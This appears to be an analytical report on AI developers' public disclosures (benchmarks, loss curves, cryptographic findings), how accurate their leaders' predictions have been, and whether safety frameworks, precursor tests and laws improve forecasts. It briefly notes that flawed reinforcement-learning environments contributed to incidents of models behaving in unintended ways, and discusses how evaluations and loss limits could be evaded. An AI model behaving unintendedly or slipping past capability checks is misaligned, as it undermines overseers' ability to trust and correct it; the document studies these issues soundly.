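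A cost of publishing stops the process early. Suppose that publishing costs the equivalent of 10 points, perhaps because it helps rivals. Developers then publish only if their score is more than 10 points above the outsiders' guess:

| Step | Guess about silent developers (no cost) | Who publishes | Guess about silent developers (cost of 10) | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Above 50 | 50 | Above 60 |
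| 2 | 25 | Above 25 | 30 | Above 40 |
| 3 | 12.5 | Above 12.5 | 20 | Above 30 |
| 4 | 6.25 | Above 6.25 | 15 | Above 25 |
| End | 0 | Everyone | 10 | Above 20 |

In general, if $k$ is the cost and $t$ is the score at which a developer is indifferent, then

$$t - k = \frac{t}{2}, \qquad \text{so } t = 2k$$

With a cost of 10, developers with scores below 20 stay silent. A developer with a score of exactly 20 gets 10 either way.

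The argument fails when a high score can hurt the developer. Suppose the test measures skill at hacking, and a regulator blocks the release of any model with a published score above 70. Customers still want a capable model, but developers with scores above 70 never publish, so the silent group includes both the weakest models and the strongest ones. Outsiders' best guess of a silent developer's score settles at about 47, and only developers with scores between 47 and 70 publish. Outsiders can then infer very little from silence, and the models they would most want to know about stay hidden.

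It also fails when outsiders don't know whether a developer ran the test. Suppose half of all developers never did, and their models are as good as anyone else's. A developer with a score of 30 can then stay silent and pass for one that never ran the test. Outsiders end up guessing that a silent developer's model would score about 41, so every tested developer with a lower score keeps quiet, even though publishing is free.

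A developer that runs many tests can also publish only the best results. If a model's scores on five tests are independent and each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, the highest will average about 83. Real benchmark scores are strongly correlated, which makes the bias smaller, but an outsider who doesn't know how many tests the developer ran can't correct for it.

The redacted assessment of Anthropic partly addresses this problem, because METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether any findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know that the missing results exist, even though they can't see them.

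The argument is harder to apply to forecasts than to test scores. It works only if outsiders can check what a developer publishes, and nobody can check a prediction about a model that doesn't exist yet. A developer with a mediocre model in training can say that it will be excellent, at least until the developer has to release the model.

### Benchmarks at launch

Launch announcements largely fit the theory. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) calls the model the company's best AI system yet and says it leads the field in areas including coding, mathematics, writing, health and visual perception. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic often puts SWE-Bench Verified first in model announcements, and that some people's job is to raise scores on that benchmark.

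Selective reporting is one explanation for this. Another is that many customers want help with programming, so a company that sells to programmers has good reason to begin with a test of fixing software bugs. The difference would show if a new model did badly on the company's favourite test. A company that wanted only to inform its customers would still put that test first, while one that wanted to impress them would lead with a different one.

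Developers published high scores on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, in 2025, even though many forecasters had expected them to withhold such results. One possible reason is that high scores drew less scrutiny than forecasters had assumed. Publishing may also help developers by showing that they test for dangerous abilities, which supports their claims to be careful, and by attracting security companies as customers. Some developer could still have kept a higher score private.

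### The loss curves

When OpenAI published its losses in November 2026, Pachocki judged that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify helping competitors. As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone. Companies need figures to discuss such limits in any detail, so the disclosure served its stated purpose.

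Publishing the chart probably put OpenAI at a limited disadvantage. Rivals learned from it how well OpenAI's models predict one set of code, and so how quickly the models were improving, but not how much computing power each model used or which changes had produced the gains.

OpenAI also stood to benefit. Raschka called the release "great and rare transparency" and took it as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued. That conclusion helps a company that needs money for larger training runs. The chart also included an internal model with a lower loss than anything OpenAI had released. The timing was favourable because, if gw is right that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, publishing such a chart a year earlier would have revealed that failure.

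The disclosure model predicts this pattern, in which a company speaks once it has good news. But the timing also has an innocent explanation. Amodei's September essay had started a public debate about pacing, and the leading companies had since agreed in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to develop common safety standards, so the figures had an obvious use in November 2026 that they would not have had a year earlier. OpenAI also left the flat years on the chart, though a company that only wanted to advertise could have started it in 2026.

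Anthropic came under pressure almost immediately. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own losses, and quoted Kokotajlo's remark that OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic. Cotra hoped that other companies would follow. Another commentator, Nathan Calvin, suspected that the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic already contained equivalent figures. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve 12 days after OpenAI's and said he was "responding in kind".

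The sequence resembles the disclosure model, since one company's publication made the other's silence more conspicuous. But Anthropic might have shared its loss curve without that pressure. In September it had published measures of how much AI research its AI systems perform, how well it oversees the actions of AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It said these would let the public, governments and outside evaluators see more of what happens inside the company.

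Anthropic's chart also let customers and investors see that something better was coming. According to 机器之心, it included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November, and the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. However, leaving these models out would have made the chart much less useful to anyone tracking the pace of development, and critics could have accused Anthropic of hiding its best work.

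In part of his reply, Kaplan argued against using the loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his objection that a developer could alter its training so that the loss looks worse although the model is no weaker, which would make the limit very easy to evade. Developers now want to report a low loss because it impresses investors, but a developer close to such a limit would want to report a higher one. The losses both companies have already published are therefore more trustworthy in this respect than any they would report under the limit.

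He also worried that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make AI behave in ways humans didn't intend. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic said that it has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and that flawed ones had contributed to some recent incidents. Admitting this brings a company little prestige, which is some evidence that Kaplan was sincere. The evidence is weak, though, because the admission also helped his argument for tracking other measures alongside the loss.

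### The cryptographic findings

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not disclose how the models had found the weaknesses or the exact dates of discovery.

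By then the companies could hardly stay silent, and without an official account the rumours would have continued. The US National Security Agency had referred to the discoveries on 2 December, and the *Financial Times* had reported the companies' role the next day (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets, after which the companies and the government coordinated their statements to calm people down.

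Their stated reasons are plausible. They test models for cryptographic ability before release because an early discovery gives defenders time to act, and they note that "American labs are not the only research labs". They also now plan to move their own systems to newer cryptographic standards by mid-2027, several years ahead of their earlier schedule. Publishing the methods before other organisations could switch would have helped attackers.

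Announcing the discovery without the methods also has commercial advantages. The companies told everyone that their unreleased models could make important discoveries, and rivals learned little about how to repeat them. The disclosure model requires claims that readers can check, but ordinary readers could not check this one because it gave no methods. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre provided a partial check. According to Constantin, the agency's chief technical officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and said it posed no immediate threat. Readers who trust the agency can accept that the weaknesses exist, but they still can't judge how much of the work the models did.

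The missing dates matter more to forecasters than the missing methods, because the dates would help them work out when models acquired this ability and how long the public didn't know about it. Outsiders could also use the dates to check the companies' statement that they reported the weaknesses "promptly". The companies could have a good security reason to withhold the dates, since a date might help an attacker guess which generation of models was strong enough to find the flaws. But withholding them would also protect a company that had been slow to report, and nothing in the public record shows which explanation is right.

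### Judging motives from conduct

Most of these disclosures are weak evidence about motive because a company could have made them for either safety or commercial reasons. Suppose a company concerned mainly with safety had an 80% chance of publishing its losses, and a company concerned mainly with its commercial position had a 60% chance. An observer who initially thought the two motives equally likely should raise the probability of the safety motive to only 57% after seeing the publication. The real probabilities of publishing may well be as close together as these invented ones.

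People within a company also have different motives. The scientist who writes a post may want shared limits, the executive who approves it may want to reassure investors, and a lawyer may have removed a figure both would have published.

A developer's conduct is better evidence of its motives when only one of them would explain it. OpenAI could promise, before knowing the results, to publish the loss of every new base model on the same text. If it kept publishing through another two years of flat results, a desire to advertise would be a poor explanation.

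## How reliable are developers' public predictions?

AI company leaders have mostly been right about the direction of progress and too early with their dates. Several of their near-term predictions came true, or roughly true, months late, so their record looks fairly good if judged by the length of the delays, but poor if judged by the number of missed deadlines. Anthropic's boldest prediction, that "powerful AI" would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027, hasn't come true so far, but its deadline is still some months away.

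### Forecasts, targets, sales claims and warnings

A forecast expresses what the speaker believes will happen, ideally with a probability, and it takes many forecasts to judge a forecaster.

OpenAI's dates for automating its own research are targets, meaning outcomes it is trying to achieve. Pachocki called them internal goals and admitted that the company might be "quite wrong" about them, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* A company can hit a target by assigning more people to it or by interpreting it generously, so graders should mainly check whether its definition has changed since it was set.

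Buyers can immediately test a sales claim about what a product does, but warnings are harder to grade. If someone warns of a 10% chance of disaster and none follows, the warning may still have been right, especially if people acted on it. A fairer test is whether the evidence at the time supported the warning.

Many statements belong in more than one category. Amodei (2026) wrote *The Adolescence of Technology* to warn readers about the risks of powerful AI, but the warning includes a dated forecast. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as thinking "we may have AI that is more capable than everyone" in one to two years, though "may" commits him to very little.

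### What Anthropic told the US government

On 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) answered a White House request for advice on AI policy, writing that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a summary on its website, Anthropic put this more strongly, writing that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. It credited this view to its chief executive's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but in that essay Amodei (2024) had written only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer.

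These statements make different predictions. "We expect" suggests a probability above 50%, and that prediction could be proven wrong by mid-2027. "Could emerge as soon as" gives only an earliest date, so it is almost impossible to prove wrong. The submission also contained the unqualified statement that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Four days later, at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said powerful AI would take another two, three or maybe four years, and put his confidence at 70 or 80 percent.

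Whether Anthropic has since moved its date depends on which statement counts as the original. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws held for another year or two. The midpoint of that range is about December 2027, which is 11 months later than the midpoint of the range on the website but three months earlier than the midpoint of the range in his talk.

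Anthropic listed four properties that powerful AI would have:

| Property | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Intellectual ability at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Met in mathematics, unclear in most other fields |
| Use of every interface open to a person doing digital work, including audio, video, mouse and keyboard | Largely met, but the reliability is unclear |
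| Working alone on complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, like a highly capable employee | Met for hours, partly met for days, not met for weeks |
| Control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections | Met as worded, but the level of skill is unclear |

AI systems have met the first property in mathematics by any reasonable standard, since they have solved the Navier–Stokes problem and hundreds of other open problems. Biology and engineering are harder to judge because it takes time to find out whether a new drug or engine works in the world. Top scientists also choose good problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, acknowledged that large gaps remained in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

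Anthropic had also tested a smaller part of research judgement, deciding what to do next. Models suggested a next step in 129 cases where a researcher had gone down an unproductive path. A separate model, which was shown how the session ended, rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model above the human's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

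The evidence on interfaces is older. According to Epoch AI, the best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was 72.6% at the end of 2025. Newer models are probably better. In Amodei's essay, powerful AI uses these interfaces with more skill than the most capable humans in the world. The list sent to the government omits that requirement, which makes the property much easier to meet.

On long tasks, METR's 27-hour time horizon is more than three working days, but only at 50% success, and a highly capable employee would succeed far more often. The last property requires only that AI can operate physical equipment. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports Pachocki's view that AI models increasingly help to command robots in warehouses, factories and laboratories. That meets the requirement as worded but doesn't show how well the models do it.

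### Greenblatt's test

In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make the prediction checkable. He inferred that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

- carry on AI research with almost no human help, at least as fast as it would go with human labour
- do nearly all the research that people can do remotely at a given company or laboratory, in most relevant fields
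- do the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely.

He would consider the prediction clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

He was doubtful mainly because existing trends were too slow. METR's trend implied a time horizon of about 16 hours by the end of 2026, and he thought models would do worse on real work inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. He also expected the last few skills needed for full automation to be unusually hard to train. He estimated that even if AI made engineers ten times faster, AI progress might be only about 70% faster.

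Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, explains how this can happen. If engineering takes up a fraction $f$ of the work and becomes $k$ times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

If engineering becomes 10 times faster ($k = 10$), an overall speed-up of 1.7 implies that engineering makes up about 46% of the work ($f \approx 0.46$). Infinitely fast engineering would raise the overall speed-up only to about 1.85, because the other 54% of the work would take as long as before.

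Anthropic had published no milestones on the way to powerful AI, so Greenblatt proposed some himself. He compressed the timeline in AI 2027 so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027.

| | Greenblatt's path to powerful AI in March 2027 | What Greenblatt expected | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of research engineers | 1.8 times in March 2026, almost 3 in June, 5 in September | About 1.75 times by the end of 2026 | About 1.6 times in spring 2026 |
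| Length of company engineering task that AI usually completes | Two weeks in June 2026, many months in September | Nearly a day by the end of 2026 | About 13.5 hours in November |

The 1.6 is Greenblatt's estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic, from Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI*. The 13.5 hours is half of METR's 27, following his method for converting METR's horizons into horizons on company work. He admits the conversion is a guess. The developers' unreleased models may also be better.

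Progress in 2026 was faster than Greenblatt expected. He also predicted that AI companies would reach about $100 billion in annualized revenue by May 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that figure in July 2026. But AI is still far behind the path he drew up for Anthropic, which had a milestone of two working weeks for June. That is 80 hours, about six times the 13.5 hours estimated for November.

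Anthropic's figures for the speed-up are much higher. In March 2026 it asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with its best model than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which would put the company ahead of the path. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and producing more doesn't necessarily speed up progress by the same amount.

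Anthropic's prediction will probably miss its early 2027 date, but a 6% chance of meeting it now looks too low. Several AI 2027 forecasters now expect AI to replace a leading company's human researchers during 2027, which would meet the first of Greenblatt's tests. If that happens in autumn 2027, Anthropic will have predicted a very important event and been wrong about its date by a few months.

### Amodei on code

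At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of "the code" in three to six months, and that it "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it. According to Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), Business Insider reported that AI, "and not software developers", could be writing all of the code in a year. But Amodei had said in the same answer that programmers would still have to decide what to build and whether its design was secure.

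Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code was clearly wrong if he meant all professional software. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt tested a more generous reading that covered only Anthropic's own code. In October 2025, seven months after making the prediction, Amodei said that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but added that it held on many teams, "not uniformly". Greenblatt, who had also talked to employees, concluded that AI wrote about half of the merged code, which is the code that engineers accept into shared projects. He estimated that the share was probably closer to 90% if it included scripts that people run once and throw away.

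Anthropic estimated that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code. It considers this figure conservative because its records leave out some AI-written lines. The share may therefore have reached 90% around then, about eight months after the deadline, though Anthropic has a strong incentive to use its own product.

Even if the prediction had come true on time, it would have revealed little about productivity. Greenblatt guessed that engineers at a company where AI writes 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

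In January 2026, Amodei went further and predicted that AI might be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish (Fortune, 2026). That period ends in January 2027. In May 2026, Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, as judged by another copy of Claude, so "most" is arguable and "all" looks very unlikely.

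### Altman and Musk

In January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. There is a reasonable case that agents did join the workforce, since customers were paying for their work. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion by early February 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The case that agents materially changed what companies produce is weaker, since AI of any kind assisted with only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, by Todd's figure.

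Data from Altman's own company suggest that he was about six months early. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. The agents' total running time did not exceed the researchers' working time until about June.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. He didn't define "smarter", but the prediction seems to have been wrong under any broad definition. At the end of 2025, the best model scored 40.7% on FrontierMath, and models could usually complete only software tasks that would take a person less than about five hours. A year later, AI has outdone every mathematician on some famous problems, but it still does much ordinary office work less well than a good employee.

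### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's research intern target has the strongest case for having been met. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, Altman set the target in October 2025, with a deadline of September 2026 for an intern-level AI research assistant. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

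Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, and judged its own success without outside measurements. The objection is sound, but OpenAI didn't invent the whole definition afterwards. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the intern as handling tasks that would take a person a few days. It also described the intern as autonomous, while the September definition puts it under human direction, so OpenAI may have relaxed the standard slightly.

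The evidence mostly measures how much researchers use agents. In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. A researcher who leaves four agents running for eight hours adds four agent-workdays to this total, even if none of them produces anything useful. OpenAI's figures on success are more informative and less favourable. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and those tasks are much shorter than the few days in the definition. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what agents wrote.

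METR's 27-hour horizon gives some outside support for the claim about tasks of a few days. OpenAI probably met its target as defined, but this is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than a correct prediction about something outside its control would be. OpenAI cautions that research as a whole probably won't speed up as much as these measures suggest.

### Why two graders disagree

In October 2026, Todd concluded that AI company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. He wrote that readers would have done well to assume that what leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months. A month earlier, the AI Forecast Ledger had listed one of five settled predictions as correct.

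Part of the difference comes from the choice of predictions, because the Ledger's loud claims tend to be bold. Only three of the five came from company executives (Amodei, Altman and Musk), and all three missed. The one hit was Yudkowsky's bet on a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI's intern target was not among the Ledger's 11 predictions. The list includes an estimate by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, that human-level AI is five to ten years away, but predictions that cautious take years to settle.

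The Ledger also grades against deadlines, while Todd is interested in the delay:

| Prediction | Time allowed | Time taken | Result at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code (at Anthropic) | 3 to 6 months | About 14 months | Miss |
| Altman: agents change companies' output (at OpenAI) | 12 months | About 18 months | Miss |
| OpenAI: research intern | 11 months | 11 months, by its own account | Hit |
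| Musk: AI smarter than any human | 21 months | More than 33 months | Miss |

What Amodei predicted took about 2.3 times as long as the longest time he allowed, and what Altman predicted took 1.5 times as long. Both results fit Todd's rule, although both predictions missed their deadlines. A forecaster whose events always took 1.5 times as long as predicted would score zero in the Ledger but could still be very useful to someone planning safeguards.

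Vague terms let graders reach different verdicts on the same events, as they did with "the code" and "join the workforce". Success rates also depend on how partial hits are counted. State of AI Report's *Predictions* lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts in an annual industry review. The success rate is 48% if partial hits count for nothing and 57% if they count for half.

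Todd's rule allows a threefold delay, so it is much less reassuring over longer periods. When Anthropic published the range on its website, the midpoint was about 22 months away. Tripling that gives five and a half years, which would put powerful AI in late 2030, and a delay of that size would be hard to call slight. The rule may not apply that far ahead, though, because Todd based it on short-term predictions.

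### Does self-interest make a forecast worse?

Executives gain from optimism, so many people discount what they say. But executives also know things that outsiders don't, including how good the next model is. Statisticians divide a forecaster's average squared error into a consistent lean, $b$, and random scatter, $\sigma$:

$$\text{MSE} = b^2 + \sigma^2$$

A developer's biased forecasts can be more accurate than those of a neutral outsider who has less information. Suppose an executive's dates are on average four months too early, with a standard deviation of three months. The typical error is $\sqrt{4^2+3^2} = 5$ months. An unbiased outsider with less information might have a standard deviation, and so a typical error, of eight months. A reader who knows the executive's bias can add four months to each date and cut the typical error to three. If the bias were ten months, the executive would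 be less accurate than the outsider.

Knowing that someone has an interest therefore isn't enough to show that the forecast is bad. Similarly, a commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten found from experience that adjusting for people's supposed motives instead of their track record is easy to justify but actively misleading.

Developers' leaders have predicted AI progress more accurately than most neutral forecasters, whose dates were too late. However, progress sped up during this period, so anyone who leaned towards early dates would have looked good, with or without private information. A slowdown would help show whether the leaders were well informed or just optimistic, because an optimist without inside knowledge would keep predicting early dates.

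Developers' predictions can also be compared with those of colleagues who have similar information. In late 2025, Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic with timelines as short as those of Amodei and co-founder Jack Clark, though he thought many people there had only somewhat longer ones. This counts against the idea that secret results made the early date obvious. The AI Futures Project gave a little weight to company researchers who kept predicting automated AI research sooner than its own forecast, but many other researchers expected that automation later.

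A company's private information should help it most in forecasting its own products over the next year, because its next model may already exist. OpenAI's intern target fits this pattern, but Amodei's prediction about code doesn't, even if it is read as covering only Anthropic.

The clearest sign of self-interest is Amodei's claim about the present, which he could have checked without any forecasting skill. He called the 90% prediction "absolutely true" when AI was probably writing closer to half of Anthropic's code on average in October 2025. Greenblatt therefore trusts specific statements in Anthropic's formal model reports, which more people check, and puts little trust in Amodei's offhand remarks.

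He was more worried that Anthropic would not admit it if its prediction about powerful AI turned out to be wrong. In 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". With a two-year margin, a prediction of early 2027 could not be proved wrong until early 2029.

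## Can rules and outside checks make developers' forecasts more trustworthy?

Rules and outside checks have done more to improve what developers disclose about existing models than what they predict about future ones. Most company policies test for warning signs instead of making long-range forecasts. Among the main legal texts, only the EU's requires developers to estimate when more dangerous models will arrive. Outside evaluators can catch a misleading summary, but the company still controls what the evaluators publish.

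### Testing for a precursor

Several developers have published safety frameworks, which name dangerous capabilities in advance and set out what the company will do if a model has them. One example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is the ability to help people with basic technical training create and deploy biological or chemical weapons. To test for this, a developer can ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how well the two groups do.

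If a model passes that test, the danger has already arrived. Developers therefore also look for precursors, which are easier abilities that should appear first. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Identify a way in which a future model could cause serious harm.
2. Choose an ability that a model would need before it could do this.
3. Design tasks that test for the easier ability.
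4. Try to get current models to do those tasks.
5. If one succeeds, stop development or deployment until the safeguards are ready.

The developer then doesn't have to predict when the dangerous capability will arrive, only that it won't arrive before the next test and the safeguards. How much time this leaves depends on the pace of progress. Suppose the precursor is completing tasks of length $h_p$, the danger begins at length $h_d$, time horizons double every $T$ months, and the developer tests every $\Delta$ months. The shortest possible warning is

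$$W = T\log_2\frac{h_d}{h_p} - \Delta$$

If the dangerous tasks are eight times as long and the developer tests every six months, it gets at least 15 months' warning when horizons double every seven months. That minimum falls to less than five months if horizons double every 3.6 months. A buffer that looked generous in 2024 could therefore have shrunk by two-thirds without any change in the policy.

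Early versions of the policies dealt with this partly by tying tests to effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms as well as more hardware. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 used a fourfold increase, or six months of improvements in post-training. It also required "informal forecasts" of whether further training and elicitation would raise the results before the next full round of tests. OpenAI promised in its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, to forecast how risks would develop so that it had time to prepare. None of these commitments required developers to publish a probability with a date, which outsiders would need to score the forecast.

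A public threshold makes it more embarrassing for a company to ignore a dangerous result. But the company still chooses the threshold and runs the test. It can also rewrite the policy, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it dropped persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework.

### Seven assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, list what has to be true for precursor tests to give real assurance about future models. They are fairly pessimistic:

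| Assumption | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| The developer has considered every relevant way a future model could cause harm | Perhaps achievable for misuse by people, though not yet; not feasible for AI acting on its own |
| The test tasks are a good measure of the precursor | Needs deep expertise for misuse; unclear how to justify for AI acting on its own |
| The dangerous capability cannot appear without the precursor | Nobody can rigorously justify this at present |
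| Testers bring out the model's full precursor ability | Perhaps justifiable for misuse; unclear for AI acting on its own |
| The gap between precursor and danger is large enough to catch | Nobody can robustly justify this |
| The developer tracks everything that makes models more capable | May be feasible if developers report honestly |
| Forecasts based on the tests are accurate | No track record yet |

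The assumption about the gap is the weakest. The two abilities might depend on some third factor and arrive together. If so, the formula above would give no warning. Howe's experiments with induction heads provide some hope, but nobody has a comparable understanding of what a model needs before it can plan a cyberattack.

The assumption about tracking is easier to meet, but developers would have to track a lot. A developer that watched only pretraining would have missed most of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3. Forecasters have built up more of a track record since 2024, but mostly in predicting benchmark scores.

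Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions, justify them and submit the justifications to outside experts. Development would stop if tests revealed unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate. For high-risk systems, they want the assumptions to hold "with very high probability".

They call this a practical measure, but if they are right that several of the assumptions can't currently be justified, a regulator who applied it strictly would have to halt much frontier development at once. Some supporters would welcome that. A less strict regulator could still require the list of assumptions, and would then have to decide openly how much doubt to accept.

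The proposal changes one important incentive. At present, a developer that doesn't look hard for a danger can carry on, but under this rule its ignorance would delay it. The developer would still have strong reasons to write persuasive justifications, and the experts would depend on it for most of their evidence.

### How a small budget can delay the warning

Even a well-chosen test can miss a threshold if the hardest tasks are too expensive to run. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated this for 2025 to 2030, with time horizons doubling about every seven months. He estimated from METR's data that a task that takes a person twice as long costs about twice as much to run. In his model, a full evaluation ranges from tasks the AI system completes 90% of the time to tasks it completes 10% of the time. Evaluators short of money drop the hardest tasks first.

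If the full range spans $w$ doublings in task length, and evaluators have a share $\rho$ of the full budget, they can cover

$$w' = \log_2\big(1 + \rho\,(2^w - 1)\big)$$

doublings. With a slope of 0.7 in METR's formula for time horizons, $w$ is about 6.3. Half the budget covers 5.3 doublings, which is a small loss. A tenth covers only 3.1, so the evaluators run no tasks harder than those the system completes about half the time.

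Leaving out the hardest tasks can delay the warning, depending on how evaluators score the results. Bova set the danger threshold at a time horizon of $2^{20}$ seconds, or roughly two weeks, and compared two scoring methods. One was a weighted score, which gives more points for success on harder tasks. Without the hardest tasks, even a very capable system can't earn those points, so evaluators notice late, or never, that it has crossed the threshold. The other, METR's method for estimating time horizons, had no such delay even on small budgets.

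The comparison probably overstates how well METR's method works. Bova generated the simulated results from the same kind of curve that the method fits, and he gave every system the same slope, although the slopes in the real data varied a lot. Fithian's finding that some doublings are much harder than others also suggests extrapolating from easy tasks is risky. Still, evaluators can't use a method like METR's unless they record each task's difficulty, so Bova's advice to record it seems sound.

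Even with better scoring, developers still pay for the tests, and they can save money and postpone an unwelcome result by leaving out the hardest tasks. A regulator could remove that temptation by setting a minimum difficulty for the hardest ones.

### What the law requires

A developer can comply with most AI safety rules by describing models it already has. The duties compare as follows:

| Source | Duties about existing models | Duties about future models |
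|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Evaluate models and report on their risks | Estimate when a model will exceed the highest risk tier reached so far |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments | None to predict capabilities |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Establish safety standards and best practices | None in Sam Altman's summary of it |

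The safety chapter of the EU code, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to sort serious risks into tiers. They must also estimate when they "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has already reached. They can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which carries large fines for violations.

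This is a real duty to forecast, but a loose one, because the company defines its own tiers and the code has no procedure for scoring the estimates. The company must give its framework to the EU's AI Office, but it only has to publish a summary, and only if that helps to assess or reduce the risks. Officials may therefore see a forecast date that outside forecasters never do.

Scoring the estimates would help, but a company might still shade them. Suppose it believes that a model will reach the next tier within a year with probability $q$, and reports $p$. It expects to pay $\lambda$ times the squared error of its forecast once the result is known, perhaps through its reputation. It also expects closer scrutiny at a cost of $k$ times the probability it reports. Its expected cost is lowest at

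$$p = q - \frac{k}{2\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $k = 0.2$, a company whose actual estimate is 40% reports 30%. If the penalty for inaccuracy were ten times as large, it would report 39%. A regulator could also reduce $k$ by basing scrutiny on test results instead of the company's own forecast, but it would lose some of the early warning that the forecast was meant to provide.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. They must publish how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. This matters because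 a company's strongest model is often one it hasn't released. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An honest forecast that turns out wrong therefore shouldn't violate the ban, but a forecast that contradicts the company's private estimate might. The law's compute threshold may become less useful for identifying capable models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 are below $10^{26}$ operations, according to Kaplan's figures. If those figures include post-training, which SB 53 counts, the duty to report on each new model doesn't cover many capable models.

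The White House accord is a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Mowshowitz quotes Sam Altman as saying that developers agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety. Such standards could usefully require companies to write down their forecasts before they see the results, but Altman doesn't mention such a requirement.

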